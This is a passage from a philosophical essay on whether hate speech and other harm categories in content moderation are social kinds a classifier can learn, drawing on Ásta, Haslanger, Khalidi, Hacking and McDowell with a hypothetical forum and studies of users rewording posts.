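What a model learns from moderators' decisions depends on why the moderators depart from the rule. Suppose they depart from it at random, because they are tired or hurried. Each of the 100 posts that meet the rule then has a 90 per cent chance of being flagged, and each of the other 900 has a 1 in 30 chance. A model that could distinguish the two groups and gave each post its more likely label would flag exactly the 100. It would have learned the rule from imperfect decisions, and its score of 0.82 against those decisions would understate how well it applied the rule.

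Now suppose the moderators all flag the same 30 insults about game servers, which the rule doesn't cover, and all miss the same 10 insults that use local slang. A capable model can learn these habits too. It would then score 1.0 against the decisions and 0.82 against the rule.

The operator could distinguish the two cases by asking a second moderator to review the same posts. If the departures are random and independent, the two moderators will agree on flagging only about 82 posts, 81 that meet the rule and one that doesn't. One moderator's decisions would then score about 0.68 against the other's. If the departures come from shared habits, they will flag the same 120 posts.

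Shared habits can become unwritten rules, so they aren't necessarily mistakes. Tallarita argues that umpires' calls differ from the written rules of baseball partly because of a shared understanding of how the game ought to work. Where a forum has such an understanding, labels taken from its moderation decisions may be better evidence of its actual rule than labels from people who have only read the policy.

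The conferral account also affects whether there is a function g to learn. Where the rule is clear, it gives each post one label, but a moderator's decision also depends on who reviewed the post and when, so the same text can receive both labels. Decisions can be predicted from the post alone only to the extent that moderators respond consistently to something in it, whether that is the base property or another feature they share a habit of responding to.

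### Objections and replies

Ásta contrasts her theory with *response-dependence*, the view that a thing has a social property if it causes a certain reaction in people, as a bad sandwich causes nausea. She objects that this view leaves no room for mistakes. If a pitch simply caused an umpire to shout "strike," the call could no more be wrong than feeling sick could.

The philosopher Esa Díaz-León answers that the property could be a *disposition* to cause the reaction under suitable conditions. The Eastwick post would be a violation if it tends to draw that verdict from trained moderators who know the context and have time to read. It would still be a violation if a tired moderator let it through, because those conditions are unsuitable. Ásta grants that this version is better, but she doubts that it captures what an error of judgment is. She also thinks a social property must come from other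 people rather than from whoever has it.

Her second point is more persuasive for gender than for posts, since a post's wording surely has something to do with whether it is hate speech. The dispositional version also describes quite well what a model learns from many moderators' decisions, which is the verdict a post tends to get. It explains less well why a particular user lost her account, because that resulted from one actual decision, which may have gone against the tendency. Díaz-León considers both theories useful for different purposes, and an account of moderation seems to need both.

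VanKammen and Rea raise a more general problem. An umpire can confer strikes because Major League Baseball conferred authority on him, and the league's own authority seems to depend on recognition by players, fans and umpires. This chain can't go back forever, because there have been only finitely many people. If it runs in a circle, nobody in it has authority to start with. If it ends with somebody whose authority no one conferred, some other theory must explain that authority, and it's unclear why that theory shouldn't explain strikes as well. They also reject the idea that a group's members could all confer standing on one another at once, because this is just a smaller circle.

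For a forum, the chain runs from the moderator to the company and then to whatever entitles the company to set rules. A mixed theory can end the chain there by holding that users collectively accept that the company decides, and its staff then confer statuses on particular posts and accounts. VanKammen and Rea would ask why collective acceptance can't explain those statuses too. One answer is that some statuses, such as suspension, begin only when somebody acts, and a theory of general rules doesn't by itself account for that act. The mixed theory gives up Ásta's ambition to explain all institutional and communal statuses by conferral, but an account of harm categories doesn't need to explain them all that way.

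Åsa Burman, another social ontologist, argues that some social properties shape people's lives without anyone noticing them. Her example is economic class in Marx's sense, which depends on a person's relation to the means of production. Someone can have fewer opportunities because of her class even if nobody perceives her as belonging to it. Ásta replies that economic class may be a material category rather than a social one, or that her theory may cover only institutional and communal categories. She leaves open which answer is better.

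The objection does little damage to a conferral theory of *violations*, because the penalties for a violation do depend on somebody's decision, but it is more serious for a conferral theory of *harm*. Hundreds of mild jokes about Eastwick, none of which a moderator would flag, could gradually drive the town's residents off the forum. The residents would have lost a place to talk even if nobody had noticed the pattern or given them or the jokes any official status. The theory also makes measurement awkward. It implies that there are no undetected violations, so an operator that estimates how much hate speech its moderators missed must be estimating how many unflagged posts have the base property.

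Roth (2021), in *The Stability of Social Categories*, asks why people track base properties if the conferral settles what belongs to a category. He suggests four reasons. The base property may be interesting in itself, as when officials label a substance hazardous because it explodes. It may help people coordinate, as a visible line of stones does for a border. It provides a standard for applying the category correctly, and it helps to justify the consequences of applying it. All four make a category stable enough to carry over from one situation to another.

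Roth thinks Ásta weakens this connection too much. She accepts that a couple becomes married even if the official wrongly judges them eligible. Roth imagines an official who knows that the groom already has a wife but takes a bribe and performs the ceremony anyway. He also describes a political prisoner convicted on false charges. On Ásta's theory, the prisoner is a criminal because she faces a criminal's constraints, whereas Roth would say that the authorities are only treating her as one. Similarly, if a moderator removes a critic's harmless post as "hate speech", we have to decide whether the post is hate speech or is only being treated as such. The critic loses the post either way, but a model trained on such removals would learn about the moderator's grudges rather than about hate speech.

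Roth also criticizes Ásta's claim that communal categories vary with context. In one of her examples, a programmer is one of the guys at work, an outsider in one bar, a butch in the next, and one of the women at her grandmother's birthday party. Roth doubts that anything so changeable is a genuine category. He suggests that many obligations in such settings come instead from what particular people owe each other. For example, a few regulars on a forum might agree never to joke about each other's home towns. One who broke the agreement would wrong the others, even though the joke violated no policy.

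This objection is weaker against harm categories than against gender, because a written policy specifies the base property and where it applies. A policy-conditioned classifier can account for labels that change between two forums because their policies differ. But if labels change from one moderator's shift to the next under the same policy, Roth's doubt applies in full, and the classifier has little to generalize from.

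Ásta treats how a status arises as a separate question from whether anyone should confer it based on the features people track, and she does not claim that those features are the right ones. For example, moderators could correctly identify every insult about place of origin and still be enforcing a category that protects nobody.

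## The ameliorative account: defining a harm category by its purpose

Moderators can apply a rule perfectly and still protect nobody. Explaining what is wrong with such a rule requires some idea of its purpose. In *Gender and Race*, Sally Haslanger (2000) developed a method that starts from the purposes a category ought to serve and then looks for the definition that would serve them best. She later called the method *ameliorative* because it is meant to improve on the concepts people already have.

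### What people mean, what they track and what they need

Haslanger's *What Are We Talking About?* (2005) contrasts this method with two others. In a *conceptual* inquiry into knowledge, for example, a philosopher asks what people mean by the word and consults intuitions about cases. In a *descriptive* inquiry, the philosopher collects clear cases and investigates what they have in common. The result may surprise everyone, as it did when chemists worked out what gold is. In an *ameliorative* inquiry, the philosopher asks why anyone needs the concept and which concept would best serve that need.

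The three inquiries can produce different answers. Haslanger calls them the *manifest concept* (roughly, the one people would state), the *operative concept* (the one their practice follows) and the *target concept* (the one that would best serve their legitimate purposes). Her son's school counted pupils as tardy if they arrived after the 8:25 bell. But on Wednesdays his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, so a pupil who arrived at 8:40 wasn't counted as tardy. The bell rule is the manifest concept, and the teacher's practice is the operative one. The target concept depends on why the school tracks tardiness. If the point is to stop pupils missing lessons, someone who arrives after the bell but before the lesson starts probably shouldn't count as tardy.

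The method also offers a way out of the dispute over whether the rule or the umpire's call makes a pitch a strike. Haslanger describes a university rule that students may get an "incomplete" only if they have submitted 80 per cent of the work. She imagines lecturers who often grant one for less, each believing that the others follow the rule. Strict colleagues would call these incompletes errors, while lenient ones would say that the practice shows what an incomplete really is. Both sides could agree on how much work each student had submitted. She suggests that the obvious next step is to ask what incompletes should be.

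Haslanger's best-known use of the method is her definition of gender. Roughly, someone is a woman if society subordinates her in some respect, such as economically or legally, and marks her out for this treatment by real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. A female whom society did not subordinate in this way would not be a woman under this definition. Haslanger accepts that result because she wants a category that picks out the people a particular injustice affects, and she hopes that one day there will be females but no women in this sense.

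### Two definitions of hate speech

The same approach can produce a definition of hate speech quite different from the broad policy. Suppose Eastwick is a poor town, and employers and landlords elsewhere in the county turn its people away because they think them lazy. Most of them live in Northgate, which is wealthy. The county's forum is choosing between two definitions, both invented for illustration.

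The broad policy uses the *symmetrical* definition, which covers insults and threats based on traits such as place of origin. It gives all groups the same protection, and moderators don't have to decide which groups are worse off.

The *asymmetrical* definition follows the pattern of Haslanger's definition of gender. A post is hate speech if

1. it presents people who share such a trait as fit for worse treatment,
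2. the surrounding society does in fact subordinate those people, and
3. posts of this sort help to keep them subordinated.

Its purpose is to stop the forum from adding to an exclusion that some groups already face.

| Post | Symmetrical definition | Asymmetrical definition |
|---|---|---|
| "People from Eastwick are lazy and can't drive." | violation | violation |
| "People from Northgate are snobs and can't drive." | violation | no violation |
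| "Eastwick families are lovely, but they'd be happier renting among their own." | no violation | violation |
| An Eastwick resident greets her friends with a nickname that outsiders use as a slur | violation, if moderators go by the word | no violation |

The Northgate post is as rude as the original, but nobody loses a job or a flat because of it. The remark about renting gives landlords an excuse, even though it insults no one. The nickname is a reclaimed slur, and researchers have audited how live platforms treat this kind of speech. Kakao's and Meta's policies are closer to the symmetrical definition.

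Which definition is better depends on the forum's purpose. If the purpose is to let Eastwick's residents take part, the symmetrical definition works poorly because it allows a post that excludes them. Moderators applying it may also punish residents for joking among themselves. The asymmetrical definition doesn't protect people from Northgate, so it is inadequate if the purpose is to spare every user abuse about their origins. A forum with both purposes could adopt two categories with two names.

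It would then have to decide which one to call "hate speech". Critics often complain that revised definitions change a word's meaning instead of capturing it, a complaint that comes up in the exchange between Haslanger and Saul in *What Good Are Our Intuitions?* Haslanger answers that an analysis meant to debunk an everyday understanding will naturally seem counterintuitive. But in an earlier paper she sets two conditions for reusing an ordinary word. The word must keep its central functions, such as helping to explain the main things people already use it to describe, and the politics of the change must be defensible. The asymmetrical definition arguably meets the first condition, since it still covers many of the posts that people have in mind when they complain of hate speech, whereas a definition that covered all criticism of the county council would fail it.

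### The same method applied to AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the method to the name of a research field. They defend a definition on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this if asked, so it is close to the manifest concept. But in practice, people in the field often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal or as belonging elsewhere.

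They want the concept to explain what unites the field's typical projects and to help reduce the harm that AI causes. They compare their definition with two narrower ones. One limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. It would leave out much typical work on present systems, and it obscures the fact that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is what was in their training text. The other treats AI safety as a branch of engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power. They argue that both definitions are also poorly suited to reducing harm, because they rule out some projects before anyone has compared the projects' merits.

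A critic might worry that the broad definition would draw effort away from preventing catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophe prevention would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than the alternatives, though they suspect that it doesn't.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger case for the first purpose than for the second. To compare the definitions' effects, they imagine a field that adopts the broad definition and ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. But a field could adopt that definition and still rank projects badly, and funders with a broad remit could divide their money among too many projects. They grant that a concept affects harm only indirectly, through decisions about research priorities and whom policymakers consult. A definition of hate speech likewise protects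 people only through what moderators and software do with it, so a forum would need to compare the definitions as its staff would apply them.

### Purposes that vary from place to place

Even a well-chosen definition may not suit every setting. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that lists of AI harms are too general to use until people in a particular setting adapt them. They take the term *vernacularization* from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it to describe how communities adopt human rights principles and rework them in their own terms. Vernacularization differs from translation, in which specialists look for local equivalents of fixed categories.

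Their example is education. A general list might define misinformation harms as false or misleading information that causes people to form false beliefs. In their version adapted for schools, the category becomes "Accuracy, Authenticity and Treatment Harms", and its consequences include weaker relationships between pupils and teachers and less trust in teaching. A pupil may spend a year building on a chatbot's faulty proof that might only annoy an engineer who checks it.

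Kennedy and Vargas Campos worked out this version themselves and offer it as one plausible result, so it doesn't show what a school would come up with. They also concede that the process is expensive and that communities with bad experiences of research may refuse to take part. The Eastwick case still illustrates their point, since a policy team in another country would be unlikely to know the local nickname or to understand why a kind remark about renting could keep a family out of Northgate.

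### Whose purposes count

The forum's owners may want to keep advertisers, its users may want lively arguments, and Eastwick's residents may want to read a thread without being mocked. Haslanger's method requires *legitimate* purposes but doesn't include a test of legitimacy. Deciding which purposes are legitimate takes a separate moral argument, and the people who write the policy usually decide when that argument ends.

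In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) press this point against AI safety. They argue that a field's definition of safety decides whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers classed as safety research, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These counts depend partly on the definition of safety they gave the models, which put most work on social bias under ethics. They chose that definition because it matches the one that governs AI companies' safety frameworks. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, a figure that doesn't depend on how the models sorted papers between safety and ethics.

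Some of those papers found that toxicity and hate speech classifiers harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. If the purpose of a hate speech category is to protect people from exclusion, a classifier that silences those people has failed, even if its F1 score is high. People who never asked how the classifier affects those speakers might not notice the failure.

The ameliorative account is relativist only to a limited extent. Haslanger allows different definitions for different concerns and doesn't claim that hers are the only acceptable ones, so whether the Northgate post is hate speech may depend on the purpose of the category. But once the forum has settled on a purpose, its staff can be wrong about which definition serves it, even if they all agree. Purposes are also open to criticism. If a council wanted "hate speech" to cover attacks on councillors, a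 definition could serve that aim perfectly and critics would still object to the aim. People with defensible but different aims, such as equal treatment and protection for the worst off, can still disagree. The ameliorative method makes that disagreement explicit but can't resolve it.

### What a definition cannot settle

Purposes can't determine the facts either. Bach, in *Real Kinds in Real Time*, argues that anyone who wants to change part of the social world has to identify and accurately describe the social kinds that already exist there. One of his examples is military drone operators, who have high rates of stress and burnout. They resemble one another because they share training and working conditions. A reformer who wants to help them has to discover this, because choosing a definition can't make it true. Bach says Haslanger exaggerates the theorist's freedom when she describes facts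 as a "disorganized jumble" until somebody selects the important ones. In his view, social institutions have already grouped many of them.

Bach allows value-led definitions, but he thinks people's freedom depends on what they are deciding. They have almost no freedom in deciding which social kinds exist now, and more in deciding how those kinds should change, which new ones to create, and how to represent and label them for political purposes. For instance, "US war veteran" combines veterans of different wars, whom he treats as distinct social kinds, because the broader category helps organise services and recognise sacrifice.

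Bach writes about kinds of people, but his argument also applies to the asymmetrical definition of hate speech. Whether society subordinates Eastwick's residents and whether remarks about renting help keep them subordinated are factual questions. If residents are leaving the forum mainly because nobody answers their posts, neither definition will keep them there. The symmetrical definition is less open to this objection when its purpose is only to treat users equally, since that doesn't require knowing why anybody leaves.

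Haslanger could reply that she never meant to ignore the facts, since she says it is no accident that her definitions point to existing social kinds. But the philosopher Charles Mills, whom Haslanger (2013) quotes in a reply to critics, warned that categories shouldn't prejudge what the historical evidence will show. The asymmetrical definition counts speech as hate speech only if it helps to subordinate people, so researchers studying "hate speech" in this sense could never discover that it doesn't. To test the claim, they need to describe the posts in neutral terms first, for example as remarks about where Eastwick's residents should live.

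Using a word in the same way also helps researchers pool what they learn. Bach points out that if "drone operator" also referred to employees of McDonald's, it would be harder to gather information about either group. Merging two "hate speech" datasets that use different definitions would cause a similar problem.

### Better definitions and old labels

Suppose the forum switches from the symmetrical definition to the asymmetrical one. Under the old definition, 100 of 1,000 posts were violations. The change removes 30 of these, mostly insults to Northgate, and adds 20 polite remarks like the one about renting, which leaves 90 violations. A model that matched the old labels perfectly still flags the original 100 posts. Only 70 of them are now violations, so its precision is 0.70, its recall is 0.78 (70/90), and its F1 has dropped from 1.0 to 0.74.

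The old score measured how well the model reproduced the old labels. The model might have reproduced them equally well if they had served no purpose, so the score was not a reason to keep them. The lower score isn't evidence against the new definition either, because nobody has yet trained the model to apply it.

The new labels may be harder for a model to learn, however. "People from Eastwick are lazy" and "People from Northgate are lazy" differ by one word, and their labels differ because of a fact about the county. In the notation y = f(p, x), x now has to include the social position of the people the post is about, unless the model already encodes it. If Eastwick prospers and employers stop turning its people away, the same insult will stop being hate speech, even though the post and the policy haven't changed. A category built for a purpose may also, like "US war veteran", combine cases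 that have too little in common for a model to find a pattern.

This kind of difficulty can reasonably count against a definition, because a rule that neither moderators nor software can apply consistently won't protect many people. But ease of learning can't be the only test. If the forum defined hate speech as any post containing one of twenty listed words, a simple program could get a perfect F1 score while leaving up the remark about renting.

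## Whether dependence on minds and conventions prevents reliable prediction

A simple program can score perfectly on a list of twenty banned words, which is a problem for the view that machines can't reliably learn harm categories because the categories depend on what people think or on rules people made up. Khalidi distinguishes dependence on minds from dependence on conventions, starting with two questions about any social kind.

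### Khalidi's two questions

1. Does the kind exist only if people have attitudes toward it?
2. Does each instance exist only if people have attitudes toward it, namely that it belongs to the kind?

He uses "attitudes" to mean beliefs and other thoughts about the kind, whether or not anyone approves of it. The answers yield three sorts of social kind.

| Examples | Must people think about the kind? | Must people think about each instance? |
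|---|---|---|
| recession, racism | no | no |
| money, war | yes | no |
| permanent resident, prime minister | yes | yes |

A recession requires people who trade, hire and save, but one could happen before anyone had the concept of a recession. A currency needs rules about money, but once those rules exist, a ten-dollar bill that falls from the press through a crack in the floor is still money, even if nobody ever thinks about it. By contrast, a person becomes a permanent resident only when officials decide that he or she qualifies.

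### Dependence on minds

All three sorts depend on minds, but Khalidi thinks this is irrelevant to whether they are real. Tigers and larvae depend on life in much the same way, and people don't consider biology less objective for that reason.

Mason (2020), in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, replies to philosophers who grant that social kinds exist but call them unreal because they depend on minds. She argues that these philosophers must identify how social kinds depend on minds and then show that this sort of dependence makes a thing unreal.

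Mason argues that if something is money only if people accept certain conditions for being money, this shows only a correlation. Similarly, if numbers exist necessarily, then marriage exists only if the number two does, but marriage doesn't depend on the number two. The stronger claim that something is money partly *because* people accept the conditions does describe a dependence, but it doesn't make money unreal. Knowing that Sacramento is the capital of California also depends partly on a mental state, the belief that it is. Mason treats statuses that officials confer in the same way, since pain also depends on minds and is real.

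She claims to have shown only that this argument against the reality of social kinds fails, not that social kinds are real. Machine learning may not depend on whether they are real. A classifier could learn to separate sentences that agree with Conan Doyle's stories ("Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street") from those that don't ("Holmes lived at 221A"), even though Sherlock Holmes never existed.

Mason also argues that people can't choose the essential properties of a kind, only which kind a word refers to. If everybody started using "money" for yellow things, yellow things wouldn't become money, because the word would have a new meaning. By this reasoning, a forum that redefines "hate speech" starts using the term for a different kind.

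### Dependence on conventions

Khalidi thinks conventions are a more serious obstacle to being a natural kind, because he requires causal links between a natural kind's properties. *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi, 2018) describes such kinds as clusters of core properties that give rise to further ones. The isotope lithium-7, for example, has three protons and a mass number of seven, and its density and melting point follow from these. Recessions could meet this condition, because unemployment, demand and trade affect one another. Money could too, since its physical properties matter to some extent, and ice could not serve as currency in a warm country.

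Suppose a legislature requires permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater. Every permanent resident will then have this ability, but only because the legislators made it a condition. Khalidi remarks that no sociologist would get a grant to study the link between residence and underwater swimming, although someone might want to know what the legislators were thinking. In his view, permanent residents are not a natural kind because a rule, rather than a causal process, connects their properties.

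Khalidi thinks a conventional kind can enter into causal patterns in two ways. Sometimes lawmakers codify a pattern that already exists. Metics, the resident foreigners of ancient Athens, probably already traded, served in the army and stayed out of politics before the constitution of 508/7 BCE formalised their status. In other cases, new patterns form after lawmakers create the category. Khalidi cites Canadian figures showing that virtually all of the roughly 1.8 million immigrants who arrived in the 1990s settled in 27 metropolitan areas. Living in a city isn't part of the definition of a permanent resident, so researchers had to discover this pattern.

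### Sorting three harm categories

The table gives one plausible way to sort three harm categories, with hate speech divided into three versions.

| Category | Must people think about the kind? | Must people think about each instance? | What links its properties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-harm content | no | no | perhaps causes |
| hate speech as contempt for a group | no | no | perhaps causes |
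| prohibited hate speech, if the rule decides | yes | no | a rule, perhaps based on causes |
| prohibited hate speech, if the moderator decides | yes | yes | a rule and decisions under it |
| content banned only because one government lists it | yes | no | a rule |

Even in a society with no concept of self-harm content, someone could write a letter urging a friend to injure herself. Such letters might have similar causes and effects on their readers. But researchers don't agree on where the category ends. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, a review, reports that they often use "self-harm", "self-injury" and "non-suicidal self-injury" interchangeably. One study coded every picture of a wound under certain German hashtags as non-suicidal, although it is very hard to tell from a post whether its author wanted to die. The review suggests using "self-harm" for deliberate acts whatever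 the intention, but excluding smoking and alcohol abuse. Smoking and alcohol abuse also injure people who know the risks, so the exclusion may reflect a difference in causes or may just be a convention. Company definitions add further conventions. For example, the Qwen team's definition includes other activities that could cause serious injury or death.

Hate speech is harder to classify because the phrase has several uses. If it means speech that expresses contempt for a group, it resembles racism, which Khalidi thinks existed before anyone had the concept. *Prohibited* hate speech, however, cannot exist without a rule against it. It is like money on the collective acceptance account and like permanent residence on Ásta's conferral account. Khalidi accepts that some kinds have more and less conventional versions, so all of these answers can be right. A dataset's makers still have to specify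 which version they are labeling.

China's advertising law comes close to the last row of the table. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first". An advertisement that uses a forbidden superlative breaks the law even if no official sees it, so by Khalidi's two questions, this category belongs with money. Yet the category seems at least as conventional as permanent residence. Khalidi only conjectures that the most conventional kinds are those whose instances somebody must think about, and lists of forbidden words are a counterexample. It is therefore safer to ask directly whether causes or rules link a category's properties.

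That question can also be hard to answer. According to one commercial tool that checks Chinese text for risky words, the ban on superlatives is meant to avoid misleading consumers. If superlatives do mislead consumers, the legislators wrote a causal pattern into law, as the Athenians did with metics. To show that content is banned *only* because a government lists it, one would have to rule out any such pattern behind the list.

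### Predicting the label and predicting from it

Philosophers who ask whether hate speech is a natural kind want to know whether the label supports further predictions, such as what a post will do to its readers. A classifier's F1 score measures only how well it predicts the label itself, so a category can be easy to classify and still support few further predictions, or the reverse.

Lithium-7 is an uncontroversial natural kind, but it looks the same as lithium-6, so no classifier could distinguish the two in ordinary photographs. Measurements of atomic mass would make the task trivial. By contrast, a forum could prohibit any post whose number of characters is divisible by seven, and a one-line program would detect these posts with an F1 of 1.0. The posts would have nothing else in common, so a researcher who found that one of them upset its readers would have no reason to expect the same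 of the next. Learning a category perfectly is therefore no evidence that causes unite its members.

Conventions can even make a category easier to learn. A community has the privileged knowledge of its own rules that Thomasson describes, so if the conditions for belonging to a category are clear, the operator can write them down and give them to a machine. A psychiatrist, by contrast, could not write down everything that makes something a case of depression.

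This advantage may disappear if the machine has only examples. Suppose a forum prohibits twenty words, and 100 posts violate the rule, five for each word. A classifier that has seen examples of only eighteen of the words catches 90 of the posts and flags no permitted ones, so its recall is 0.90 and its F1 about 0.95. If the list is arbitrary, the classifier can't infer the other two words without seeing the list or examples of them. If all twenty are insults for the same group, it might guess the missing two from how people use them. Causal unity isn't necessary for learning a category, but it can help a classifier recognize cases its examples don't cover.

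Rule-makers also have reasons to create categories that lack unity. Smit and Buekens (2023) imagine a village where anyone who hurls a burning torch into a lake is a "firecaster" and gets a medal. Some players start kicking their rivals just before the throw, so the village decides that the victims should get medals too. It can either count them as firecasters or keep the definition and change the rule about medals. The same people get medals either way, but if the village changes the definition, "firecaster" covers both people who threw well and people who got kicked, and is useless to anyone studying what makes a good thrower.

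A forum that wants to remove posts revealing people's home addresses could add them to its definition of hate speech or ban them under a separate rule. Users would notice little difference, but the training labels for "hate speech" would change. A capable classifier could learn to recognise both insults and addresses, and a high test score on the combined category wouldn't show that it had learned two unrelated things.

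Labels can also support further predictions because institutions act on them. Brewer (2025), in *Regulatory Kinds*, argues that racial categories work this way. Hospitals, schools and census offices use them as if they were stable, and this repeated use makes them useful for prediction even though no underlying cause unites their members. Similarly, if several platforms shared a database of hate speech labels, a label on one platform could predict a suspension on another. Khalidi could treat this as a new causal pattern around a conventional category, while Brewer would say that the category only behaves like a natural kind. The prediction works on either view, but only while the platforms keep acting on the label.

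### When people respond to the category

So far, the posts have stayed the same while somebody classified them. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) describes how people can react to a classification. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality, and more and more unhappy people showed the expected symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many became a standard symptom. Hacking calls this interaction a *looping effect*. Laimann (2020) divides it into two phases, in which people first change in response to a classification and experts may then revise the classification because the people have changed. Tsou (2025) gives a less dramatic example, in which people diagnosed with depression come to express it as guilt because that is the stereotype.

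Hacking stresses that names don't change people by themselves, since institutions, experts and popular beliefs also contribute. By 2006 he had also rejected the idea that "interactive" human kinds form a class of their own. Bacteria also change when doctors classify and treat them, although bacteria aren't aware of the classification.

People can change how they post in response to a policy. When Instagram blocked searches for the hashtag #selfharm, users adopted variants such as #selfharmmm. The review *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* reports that results for these variants grew substantially in number over 150 days. *Digital mental health and hidden support* reports that some TikTok users call their scars "tiger stripes", and suggests that such phrases may help users avoid detection but may also signal membership of a group.

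Machine learning researchers study this as *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of hospital patients who exaggerate their symptoms because a "high-risk" label brings extra care. In the notation y = f(p, x), people change x to x′.

How a change in wording affects a classifier depends on what the rule prohibits. Suppose a forum bans encouragement of self-harm in any wording, and its classifier catches 90 of 100 violating posts. If 40 of the 100, chosen at random, had used a code the classifier had never seen, its recall would fall from 0.90 to about 0.54, although the category is the same. If the forum instead bans one particular hashtag, users who stop using it comply with the rule. The classifier can still apply the rule perfectly, even though the encouragement continues.

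### Changed wording in 200,000 videos

Zhao measured this kind of rewording in 200,913 captioned Chinese "movie recap" videos, in which a narrator retells a film's plot. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, at least 73 of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with a much larger following. Zhao used software to extract the captions, then used the language model GPT-4o to identify words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters and infer the original words. Zhao checked the results by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

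About 80 per cent of the channels altered words, but only 15 per cent of the videos contained any. Creators altered words about killing most often, in 5.5 per cent of occurrences, compared with 3.2 per cent for words about death and 1.8 per cent for superlatives and similar terms. These figures are lower bounds, because the method missed emojis, omitted words and euphemisms.

Douyin's vice-president has said that its restrictions on superlatives apply only to e-commerce and not to ordinary users. Yet creators altered these words 10,082 times, and only 498 of the videos contained embedded advertisements. A category from advertising law seems to have spread to captions that advertise nothing. If so, this is an example of Khalidi's second route, because the law doesn't require creators to alter words such as "first" when they retell a film.

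The study can't establish why creators did this, because it has no record of what Douyin removed and doesn't compare captions from before and after a rule changed. To infer the creators' reasons, Zhao restored the original words in a 5 per cent sample of the captions and ran it through two commercial checkers that some creators use. The checkers flagged only 61 of the 171 words creators had altered, and most of the words they flagged were ones creators had left alone. Creators altered superlatives more often in videos with advertisements than in other videos from the same channels on the same day (3.0 against 2.2 per cent), but altered words about the police less often (1.3 against 3.3 per cent). The overall pattern fits Zhao's conclusion that creators respond to what they *believe* platforms punish, but we can't tell from it how accurate those beliefs are.

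English speakers who write "unalived" for "killed" may be doing the same thing. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that many users believe in a secret list of forbidden words, and that their behaviour shapes the algorithms whether or not the list exists. A classifier can't simply treat altered spellings as signs of a violation, since a caption that says a film's villain kills someone may break no rule.

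How users react may also depend on who enforces the rules. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed about 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users complied more and censored themselves less after a bot moderated them than after a person or a moderation team did. Bots may handle different cases from people, so the data don't prove that the bots caused the difference. If the bots did cause it, replacing human moderators with a classifier would change the posts that the classifier has to judge.

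Rewording is limited because viewers still have to understand it. A caption writer can replace part of a word with a letter only if the audience can work out the word, and a model that knows the language and the context may work it out too. GPT-4o recovered many of the original words in Zhao's study, although a person had to check its answers and nobody knows how many it missed. But a model that recovers every word still has to judge whether the post is cruel, hateful or harassing.

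## Whether evaluative categories have a pattern that can be learned

Someone who calls a post cruel or harassing describes it and condemns it at the same time. Philosophers call such concepts *thick*. Calling something "bad" or "wrong", which are *thin* concepts, condemns it without describing it in much detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "selfish" as an example of a thick concept. Calling an act selfish criticises it, but a bad act is selfish only if the person puts herself ahead of others to some degree.

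"Harassing", "degrading" and "exploitative" are typical of the thick terms in usage policies. To harass people is to go too far in repeatedly giving them attention they don't want. Without "too far", this definition would include a bank that writes to a borrower every week about an unpaid loan, which most people wouldn't call harassment in itself. To degrade people is to present them as less worthy of respect than they are. An exploitative offer takes unfair advantage of someone's need. Each definition contains an evaluation ("too far", "worthy", "unfair"), and a drafter could remove it only by finding a neutral description that covers the same cases.

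If an evaluative category can be described in non-evaluative terms, a classifier could learn to detect what the description covers and ignore the evaluation. Otherwise, it is less obvious what the classifier would be learning.

### McDowell's outsider

The philosopher John McDowell raised this problem in a 1981 essay attacking the view that a value judgment has two separable parts, detecting a neutral feature and having an attitude towards it.

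Most philosophers accept that if one remark is cruel and another isn't, the two must also differ in some other way, such as their wording or their audience. This is called *supervenience*. McDowell pointed out that it doesn't require all cruel acts to share a neutral feature. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from the philosopher Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but the pain of a spinal tap doesn't make the procedure cruel. Ordinary facts make each cruel act cruel, yet those facts may have nothing else in common.

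*Shapelessness* is the thesis that the things an evaluative term applies to share no pattern that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. The thesis also rules out patterns that can't be found just by thinking about the term's meaning. Chemists, for example, had to investigate water to discover that it is H2O. If "cruel" is shapeless, no investigation will find a non-evaluative pattern that cruel things share.

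McDowell's argument about outsiders runs roughly as follows:

1. If a neutral description covered exactly the things that are degrading, someone could learn to pick them out without understanding why anyone objects to them.
2. Nobody could do this reliably in new cases.
3. So no neutral description covers exactly those things.

Suppose a woman doesn't understand why anyone minds being looked down on, and she studies a forum's past moderation decisions. The moderators called "People from Eastwick are lazy" degrading, along with many similar insults, so she concludes that degrading posts are those that attribute faults to a town's residents. She would then miss the remark that Eastwick families would be happier renting among their own. She would also wrongly flag a report that many people in Eastwick have unpaid parking fines.

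McDowell's outsider can't take up the insiders' point of view even in imagination. An atheist who understands what blasphemy means to believers isn't an outsider in this sense, although he rejects their judgment.

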